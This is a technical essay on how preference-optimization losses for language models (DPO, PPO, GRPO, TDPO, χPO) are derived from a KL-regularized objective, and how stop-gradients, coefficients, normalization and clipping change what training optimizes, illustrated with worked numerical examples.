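# How preference-optimization losses change between derivation and training

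## From a stated objective to a loss that can be trained

Preference-optimization methods train a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. They are used after the model has learned to continue text and, usually, after fine-tuning on example answers. Comparisons are useful at that stage because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

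For most of these methods, researchers first write down an objective, a quantity that the ideal model would maximize. They then derive a loss from it under stated assumptions. A loss is the number that a training program reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. The loss in the code, the trained loss, often differs from the derived loss because someone has frozen part of the expression, put a coefficient in front of a term, divided by a length or capped a ratio. Each such change is a modification, and what is lost by making it depends on what the derivation established.

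### The objective

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this probability is the product of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model that the policy should stay close to, usually a copy of the same model saved after fine-tuning on example answers.

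The data are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator chose the second, longer answer. The pair records which answer the annotator preferred, but not by how much.

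Suppose for now that a reward function $r(x,y)$ scores responses. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where the KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. This is the reverse KL divergence, because the average runs over the policy; the forward version averages over the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

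The objective penalizes drift from the reference policy because the reward usually comes from another neural network, fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and a policy that drifts far enough can produce responses that this network scores too highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety, whereas reward alone would push the policy towards a single high-scoring answer.

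A response is a sequence of discrete choices, so the reward cannot be differentiated through the sampled text with respect to $\theta$. The two ways around this are to solve the objective algebraically or to estimate its gradient from samples.

### Solving it

Fix a prompt. The reward and the KL divergence are both averages over $y\sim\pi$, so they fit under one expectation:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

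Divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum, and write $r/\beta$ as $\log\exp(r/\beta)$ so that all three terms merge into one logarithm:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\Big].$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum the partition function, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ makes it a proper distribution, and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ outside compensates:

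$$\min_\pi\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so only the KL term affects the optimum. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the optimum is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The larger $\beta$ is, the less these multipliers differ between responses and the closer the policy stays to the reference.

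The minimum ranges over all probability distributions, including ones that no particular network can represent. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100.

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

The reward still has to come from somewhere. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links hidden scores to observed choices:

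$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give two responses even odds of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because these probabilities depend only on the gap, adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, so the absolute level of a reward can't be determined from comparisons.

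The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward network by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, then trains the policy against that network. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) merges the two stages. Take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

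Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum that nobody could compute drops out. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of policies alone. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable $\pi_\theta$, choose the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

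$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$ is the implicit reward, and the difference in the brackets is the log-ratio of policy to reference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form is not restrictive, provided the reference gives every response a positive probability. If we group together all reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt, each group contains exactly one function of this form.

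Liu and colleagues point out that DPO inherits the assumptions that a single score per response explains people's choices and that the Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices. The recipe also samples both responses in a pair from the reference policy. In practice, people reuse public datasets that other models produced, so the data may depart from the recipe even before anyone changes the loss. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues reduce the mismatch by first fitting a reference policy to the chosen responses.

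The original PyTorch code in the paper's appendix computes the loss term for term as in the formula above. Its one call that detaches a quantity from the gradient applies only to the implicit rewards, which the function returns alongside the loss.

### What each factor of the gradient does

Write $u=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference policy is constant, so

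$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so the difference in the last bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. This difference is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one, exactly one half when the two are tied, and close to 0 when the chosen response leads by a large margin. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the whole step and also appears inside the weight, where it determines how far the probabilities must move before the weight shrinks. At $\beta=0.1$, the default in the paper, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 to produce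 a margin of 1.

(The paper's appendix has the two responses the wrong way round inside the sigmoid, which would give the most weight to pairs already in the right order. The formula in its main text is the correct one.)

The weight is also the only place where the reference policy enters the gradient. Setting it to 1 removes the reference, leaving a gradient that only raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues tried this under the name "unlikelihood", and on summaries of Reddit posts the model produced long runs of the word "when". They attributed this to unconstrained minimization of the rejected response's likelihood, since nothing in the loss limits how far that likelihood is pushed down.

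Even with its weight, the loss constrains only the relative probabilities of the two responses, so both can fall. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training often lowers both, with the rejected response's probability falling further.

### One prompt, two responses

For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, $a$ and $b$, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 under the reference policy and rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier is $e^{1/0.5}\approx 7.389$ for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 1.478 and 0.8, which sum to $Z=2.278$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.649 for $a$ and 0.351 for $b$.

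The implicit rewards at this optimum are $0.5\log(0.649/0.2)=0.588$ and $0.5\log(0.351/0.8)=-0.412$. Both are lower than the true rewards by $\beta\log Z=0.412$, so their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators with these rewards would choose $a$ 73.1% of the time and $b$ 26.9%. The table gives the average DPO loss of four policies when labels follow those proportions and, in the last column, when every label favours $a$.

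| Probability of $a$ | Objective | Margin of $a$ over $b$ | DPO loss, 73/27 labels | DPO loss, $a$ always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 (reference) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.649 (optimum) | 0.412 | 1.00 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 0.900 | 0.327 | 1.79 | 0.636 | 0.154 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0.195 | unbounded | unbounded | approaching 0 |

With mixed labels the derivation holds, and the policy that maximizes the objective also minimizes the loss. At this policy, the gradient formula gives a weight of 0.269 to each pair with $a$ chosen and 0.731 to each pair with $b$ chosen. The two kinds of pair occur in the opposite proportions, 0.731 and 0.269, so their contributions to the gradient cancel.

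In the last column, where every label favours $a$, the loss keeps falling as the policy moves past the optimum, for any positive $\beta$. The policy that training approaches scores slightly worse on the objective than the untouched reference. The same happens with a dataset that holds each pair once, with one label, unless something else limits the policy, such as what the network learns from similar prompts or an early end to training. Although the objective includes a KL penalty, the loss itself limits how far the policy moves from the reference only if the labels disagree.

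### Estimating the gradient instead

The other route leaves the objective unsolved. For one prompt, the expected reward is $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Differentiate it and use the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\nabla\log\pi$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over samples, so a program can estimate it by generating responses, scoring them and weighting the gradient of each log-probability by its score. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can come from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. RLHF usually handles the KL penalty by subtracting $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ from each response's reward, although estimating the penalty from samples has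 its own complications.

Such estimates are noisy. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, every sampled response has its probability pushed up strongly, and only the small differences between these pushes show which responses are better. The remedy is to subtract from each reward a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the response being scored. This does not change the expected gradient, because $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, $A$.

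In code the loss is $-A\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, with $A$ held constant, as in the derivation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes it as an expression built so that automatic differentiation returns the policy gradient. The derivation justifies the direction of the expected parameter update. The loss value is not the expected reward, so a falling loss curve does not by itself mean the policy is improving.

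Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from that paper, became the standard choice for early RLHF. It repeats a loop:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and keep a frozen copy of it, the old policy.
2. Score the responses.
3. Compute advantages, with a second network (the critic) predicting the reward still to come at each token and so providing the baseline.
4. Update the policy with several gradient steps on the same batch.

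After the first of those steps, the current policy differs from the old policy that generated the samples. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio, which is the current policy's probability of a token divided by the old policy's. It also uses clipping to limit the ratio's effect on the objective.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that keeps the loop but saves memory by dropping the critic, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward as a baseline, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in a group of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct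 response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets $-0.58$. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. *OR Else* (2026) observes that the group-based advantage and the clipped loss can be changed independently.

### Four kinds of modification

A stop-gradient, written sg, lets a loss use a quantity's value without training the model to change that quantity. It passes the number through unchanged and treats it as a constant in differentiation. TDPO, a token-level method related to DPO, applies a stop-gradient to a KL term. CISPO, which is related to GRPO, applies one to the clipped importance ratio. Lambert explains that the ratio then only weights each token's gradient, and no token drops out of the update.

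A loss can combine several aims that have no common scale by weighting its terms with coefficients. PPO needs a coefficient for the critic's error when the policy and the critic share parameters, and it can take another for an exploration bonus. Preference-optimization losses have used coefficients since the time of DPO. The loss of SLiC-HF, which dates from the same period, adds a weighted term for the likelihood of a good response, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025).

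Normalization keeps long responses, or prompts with widely spread rewards, from dominating the update. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens and tends to grow in magnitude with length, so many losses divide by the number of tokens. Lambert writes that in the usual per-token form of PPO, this division comes from common implementation practice rather than a formal derivation.

Generating text is slow, so it is more efficient to take several training steps on each batch of samples. Schulman and colleagues warn that doing this with the plain policy-gradient loss is "not well-justified" and often leads to destructively large updates. Clipping addresses this by removing the incentive to push the importance ratio outside a narrow band around 1. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate a trust region (a limit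 on how far one update may move the policy) without the second-order computations that earlier trust-region methods required.

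## What it would take for a derivation to justify a loss

A derivation ends in a formula and a training run ends in a policy. Papers seldom write out the argument that connects the two, but it has to run roughly like this:

1. The objective states what the developers want, so a policy that scores higher on it is a better policy.
2. The derivation's assumptions hold, so the policy that minimizes the derived loss also maximizes the objective.
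3. The trained loss is the derived loss.
4. The optimizer gets near the minimum of that loss.

The derivation of a policy-gradient method supplies only an update direction. It justifies the loss only if the code produces that direction and following it leads to a good policy.

By definition, every modification makes the trained loss differ from the derived one. Most also affect one of the derivation's other premises, often because someone wanted to make that premise hold. Clipping and stop-gradients mainly help the optimizer, and stop-gradients do so by preventing it from lowering the loss in ways the designer did not intend. A coefficient changes the trade-off between aims, and therefore the objective. Normalizing rewards within a group also changes the objective, because it changes how much each prompt counts. Dividing a log-probability by length changes the score that explains people's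 choices under the Bradley-Terry model, so it replaces one assumption about annotators with another.

### How much support can survive

A modified loss may keep part of its derivation's support. The table runs from the strongest grade to the weakest.

| What survives | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same update direction | Do the two expected gradients agree at every parameter setting, up to a positive constant? | Subtracting a baseline from the reward |
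| Different updates, same optimum | Is the derived optimum still the only minimizer? | Clipping a margin at a value that the optimum never exceeds |
| An approximation with a known error | Does a proof bound the difference by something one can measure or set? | Treating the implicit reward as linear in the parameters when $\beta$ is large |
| A different objective, found by re-derivation | Can one write down a function whose gradient is the new update? | Detaching a weight that depends only on the term it multiplies |
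| No more than a motivation | Do all the tests above fail? | Dividing by length because long responses dominated an earlier run |

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF and DPO assuming unlimited data and exact optimization. If the model classes contain the true reward and the optimal policy, both methods recover that policy, but their updates differ, so they take different paths and converge at different speeds.

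That condition matters when, for example, someone multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a fixed positive weight to emphasize some pairs over others. If the policy can reproduce every preference probability exactly, it can minimize every pair's loss at once, so the weights make no difference. Otherwise it has to trade errors on one pair against errors on another, and the weights determine the trade-off.

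Researchers have re-derived REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, for samples from policies other than the one being trained, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) connects GRPO's normalized rewards to an objective built on the arcsine function.

### The strain on unmodified DPO

For DPO's derivation to justify the loss, the implementation must be faithful and other requirements must also hold. One is coverage, meaning that the preference pairs include the kinds of response the trained policy might produce.

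*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy assigns probability $1/2$ to a safe response with a true reward of 0.5, and $1/(2n)$ to each of two rare responses, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. The remaining probability goes to a fourth response, which also has a reward of 0. The learner is given that one of the rare responses has a reward of 1, but not which one. However large $n$ is, there is a substantial chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the fitted reward may favour the wrong one.

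With $n=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, DPO in that situation puts 94% of its probability on the worthless rare response. The expected true reward falls from 0.30 under the reference policy to 0.03. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this but is too weak. If rewards span a range $R$, the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by as much as $\exp(R/\beta)$, which here is about 22,000.

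Their remedy, called χPO, changes one line of DPO. If $z$ is the ratio of policy to reference probability, DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$, and χPO's is $\beta(z+\log z)$. The extra term comes from adding a second penalty to the objective. This penalty, the chi-squared divergence, amounts to the average of $z$ over the policy's own responses. Huang and colleagues choose it because it limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves away from the responses the model was fitted on. The largest multiplier is now roughly $1+R/\beta$, or 11 in the example. Given the same wrong reward, χPO puts 72% of the probability on the safe response and 26% on the worthless rare one, for an expected reward of 0.36.

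The number of preference pairs χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, whereas the number DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves a bound like χPO's for a method that combines several policies, provided their joint estimates of reward gaps err on the low side.

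χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards at $2R$. The optimum already satisfies that limit, so the clip leaves it in place while removing the gradient from pairs beyond the limit. Someone who had found the $z+\log z$ line by trial and error would have had trouble defending it against DPO's derivation, yet it repairs a fault that the derivation ignores.

Preferences also may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward. Suppose a tenth of the labels are coin flips. A true reward gap of 3 then gives the better response a win rate of 91% instead of 95%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 91% win rate corresponds to a gap of 2.28, so DPO fits that gap instead of 3.

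*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses this kind of corruption. DPO's error grows in proportion to the share of coin flips, while the error of two-stage RLHF grows only with the square of that share if the reward network is flexible enough. The RLHF result assumes that the network can express a reward that close to the true one. Training may not find that reward, because fitting the network to the same labels with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss still trains it toward the same shrunken gaps.

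DPO's derivation also assumes that the policy network can represent the optimal policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out what happens when it can't. Among the implicit rewards that the network can express, DPO picks the one whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each comparison by its frequency in the data.

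Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. Training starts from $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely.

- If nearly all pairs compare the first response with the third, training raises $\theta$, since the first really is better. At $\beta=1$ it settles near $\theta=1$. The probability of the best response has then dropped from 33% to 9%, and the expected reward from 1 to 0.85.
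- If nearly all pairs compare the first response with the second, $\theta$ settles near $-0.5$ and the expected reward rises to 1.20.

The two cases differ only in the mix of comparisons. In both, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the data are unlimited, the reference policy covers every response, and the minimization is exact.

A one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model, but even a network with billions of parameters has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data a trainable offset to its implicit reward. A penalty steers these offsets towards reward changes that would not affect RLHF's solution, at least when $\beta$ is large and the paper's linear approximation is accurate.

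They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the exam-style questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's large gain fits their diagnosis, but the offsets can also supply part of each pair's margin, which weakens the training on that pair. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

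The objective is also open to doubt. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference policy that already matches human preferences on some prompts and does badly on others. They prove, under mild assumptions about the labels, that if a minimizer of a DPO-type loss does better than the reference policy on the bad prompts, it must do worse on the good ones. Every margin is zero at the reference policy, and for almost any set of labels the loss falls as the margins move away from zero, whether or not the policy needed changing. Hu and colleagues therefore drop the implicit reward, state the properties a minimizer should have, and construct losses whose minimizers have them.

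*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that gradient ascent approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Its guarantee for the resulting policy uses $n^2$ steps for $n$ training examples. For 60,000 examples, that is 3.6 billion steps, whereas fine-tuning runs typically take thousands.

### A standard update that follows no objective

Reinforcement learning has had a gap between derivation and code for decades. In tasks with many steps, researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. In the policy gradient of this discounted objective, the term for the action at step $t$ is also multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Most implementations omit this second factor.

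Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, ask whether the shortened update is the gradient of some other objective, and prove that in general it is not. The proof uses the fact that differentiating a smooth function twice gives the same result in either order. Take a task with two choices in a row. The agent makes the right first choice with probability $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and the right second choice with probability $\sigma(\theta_2)$, and it earns 1 if both are right. Without the outer factor, the two components of the expected update are

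$$F_1=\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2),\qquad F_2=\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ were the partial derivatives of one function, then $\partial F_1/\partial\theta_2$ would equal $\partial F_2/\partial\theta_1$. The first is $\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$ and the second is $\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$, so they are equal only when $\gamma=1$.

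In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, exact updates that omit the factor drive the agent's total reward towards $-99$, when the opposite behaviour would earn 99. The limiting policy is also the worst possible one under the discounted objective. All eight popular algorithms they reviewed omit the factor, and only one of the eight papers mentions it.

Yet these methods work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas leave open why. They also point to temporal-difference learning, a standard way of predicting future rewards. Its expected update is not generally a gradient either, but it provably converges to a sensible answer when the predictor is linear. An update without an objective can therefore still be justified in another way, such as by a convergence proof.

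Language-model training usually applies no discount, so this fault rarely arises there, but the same test applies to stop-gradients. Suppose a loss multiplies a term $f(\theta)$ by a detached weight $w(\theta)$, so that the update follows $w\nabla f$. The cross-derivatives match only where $\nabla w$ and $\nabla f$ are parallel. They are always parallel if the weight is a function of the term itself, $w=h(f)$, and the update is then the gradient of $H(f)$, where $H'=h$. If the weight depends on something else, such as the probability of a different response, the update is generally not the gradient of any function.

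### Suggestion, decoration and re-derivation

One response is to use derivations only to propose losses, and to judge those losses by experiment. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, show why such proposals are useful. They translate preference losses into logical statements about which predictions a model should make. The DPO loss uses four predictions, for two responses under two models, and their scheme allows up to 4.3 billion variants of it, too many to train. They start from a loss that works, find its logical meaning, alter that meaning, turn the result back into a loss and test it.

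A more critical view is that experiments produced the result and the mathematics was added for show. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticize what they call "mathiness", a mixture of formal and informal claims that are too loosely connected. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used optimizer. The paper includes a convergence theorem for convex problems, although it is about non-convex ones, and other researchers later found the proof wrong. Adam's usefulness did not depend on the theorem. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. They also want ablations, but concede that an important result may be worth publishing before anyone has run them.

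The two views are compatible as long as a paper claims only that its derivation suggested the loss. They conflict when a paper derives one loss, trains another and credits the theorem with the gain. Still, a good derivation can do more than suggest a loss. The analysis behind χPO identifies in advance the kind of dataset on which DPO will fail, which a benchmark score on another dataset would not reveal.

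Re-derivations deserve the most suspicion, because it is often possible to find an objective that fits an existing loss. A lemma of Huang and colleagues shows that any policy that gives every response a positive probability maximizes the expected reward minus the KL penalty when the reward is the policy's own implicit reward. The model that Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood training reduced to repeating "when" is therefore optimal too, for an objective that rewards repeating "when". Huang and colleagues get a guarantee only by combining the lemma with a bound on the distance between the implicit reward and the true one.

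Finding an objective for a whole update rule is harder than finding one for a single finished policy, because the cross-derivative test can show that no such objective exists. Even if one exists, it is informative only if it implies something nobody used to find it, such as where the optimum moves when $\beta$ doubles or which ablation should hurt performance. If the objective is one that nobody would have chosen, the modification is either a mistake or helps for some other reason, and researchers can design experiments to find out which.

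## Stop-gradients in preference losses

In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, a programmer applies a stop-gradient by detaching a quantity in the loss. In formulas the operator has two properties:

$$\text{sg}(z)=z,\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\text{sg}(z)=0.$$

No ordinary function of the parameters has both properties unless it is constant. When a loss contains a stop-gradient, its value therefore no longer determines its update.

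### Same value, different update

Gradient descent on the loss $x^2$ shrinks $x$ towards zero. The expression $2\,\text{sg}(x)^2-x^2$ equals $x^2$ at every $x$, but its derivative is $-2x$ because the stop-gradient $\text{sg}(x)$ is treated as a constant. A descent step of size $\eta$ therefore turns $x$ into $(1+2\eta)x$. Starting from $x=1$ with $\eta=0.1$, the first three steps give 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, and the logged loss rises from 1 to 2.99. The minimum is still at zero, but training moves away from it unless it starts there.

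In the product $xy$, detaching $x$ gives $\text{sg}(x)\,y$, with the gradient field $(0,x)$. This field fails the cross-derivative test of Nota and Thomas because the derivative of its first component with respect to $y$ is 0, while the derivative of its second component with respect to $x$ is 1. Adding up the change that the field implies along each side of the unit square, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and back, gives 1. For the gradient of a function, the total would be 0, because the function has the same value at the start and end of the path. In training, $x$ stays fixed and $y$ changes by $-\eta x$ at every step, without end.

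Some stop-gradients are harmless. For example, the policy-gradient loss holds the advantage constant because its derivation requires it. Other stop-gradients, such as those on KL penalties or CISPO's importance ratios, need separate justification.

### Where TDPO's KL terms come from

In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that during DPO training the policy drifts from the reference faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. To control the drift at each token, they started from a token-level objective.

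Let $s$ be the prompt plus the tokens written so far. $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z)$ is the expected reward still to come if the next token is $z$ and the reference policy writes the rest. Subtracting its average over the reference policy's own next tokens gives the advantage $A_{\text{ref}}(s,z)$. At each prefix the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A_{\text{ref}}(s,z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

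The algebra that solved the DPO objective gives $\pi^*(z\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\exp(Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z)/\beta)$. This time the partition function depends on the prefix. Two responses to the same prompt pass through different prefixes, so their partition functions don't cancel as they did in DPO. They do cancel inside each advantage, because $Z(s)$ is the same for every next token and the advantage subtracts an average over next tokens. What remains is

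$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The last term is a forward KL divergence, although the objective contains only a reverse one. It is the baseline in another form rather than a penalty added by design. *TGDPO* (2025) starts from a similar token-level formula but uses a different argument to eliminate the partition function instead of turning it into a KL term.

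Write $D(y)$ for the sum of these forward divergences over the prefixes of a response, and $u$ for DPO's margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model the derived loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u-\delta)\big],\qquad \delta=\beta D(y_l)-\beta D(y_w).$$

TDPO1 and DPO have different optimal policies. DPO's multiplies the reference policy's probability of a next token by the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference policy's continuations, while TDPO1's multiplies it by $\exp(\bar{r}/\beta)$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over those continuations. TDPO1 therefore gives less credit than DPO does to an opening that usually leads to poor answers and occasionally to an excellent one. The reference policy scores zero on TDPO1's objective at every prefix, so TDPO1's optimal policy has a non-negative expected advantage at every prefix, and by a lemma of Zeng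 and colleagues its expected reward is at least the reference policy's.

### Detaching half of the difference

The gradient of TDPO1 is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-u+\delta)\big(\nabla_\theta u+\beta\nabla_\theta D(y_w)-\beta\nabla_\theta D(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

A descent step raises DPO's margin and pulls the policy back towards the reference along the rejected response. Along the chosen response it increases the divergence. Zeng and colleagues explain that the loss widens the gap between the chosen token and its baseline, partly by lowering the baseline, which speeds up training. They preferred stability to speed, so they detached the chosen response's term and put a coefficient $\alpha$ on the difference:

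$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(u-\alpha\big(\beta D(y_l)-\text{sg}(\beta D(y_w))\big)\Big)\Big],$$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-u+\alpha\delta)\big(\nabla_\theta u-\alpha\beta\nabla_\theta D(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

With the stop-gradient, the divergence on the chosen response affects only the weight that multiplies the gradient. At $\alpha=0$, the loss is the same as DPO's. At $\alpha=1$, it has the same value as TDPO1's loss for every policy.

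That shared value preserves less than one might expect. Take two responses $a$ and $b$, and let annotators prefer $a$ with probability $q$. At the optimum of TDPO1, share times weight is $q(1-q)$ for both kinds of pair, and their contributions cancel as they did for DPO. For TDPO2 at $\alpha=1$ they leave a remainder:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2}=\beta\,q(1-q)\,\nabla_\theta\big(D(a)+D(b)\big).$$

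A descent step from the derived optimum lowers both divergences and moves the policy back towards the reference. The optimum from the Bradley-Terry derivation still has the lowest loss value, but training that starts there will generally move the policy away from it.

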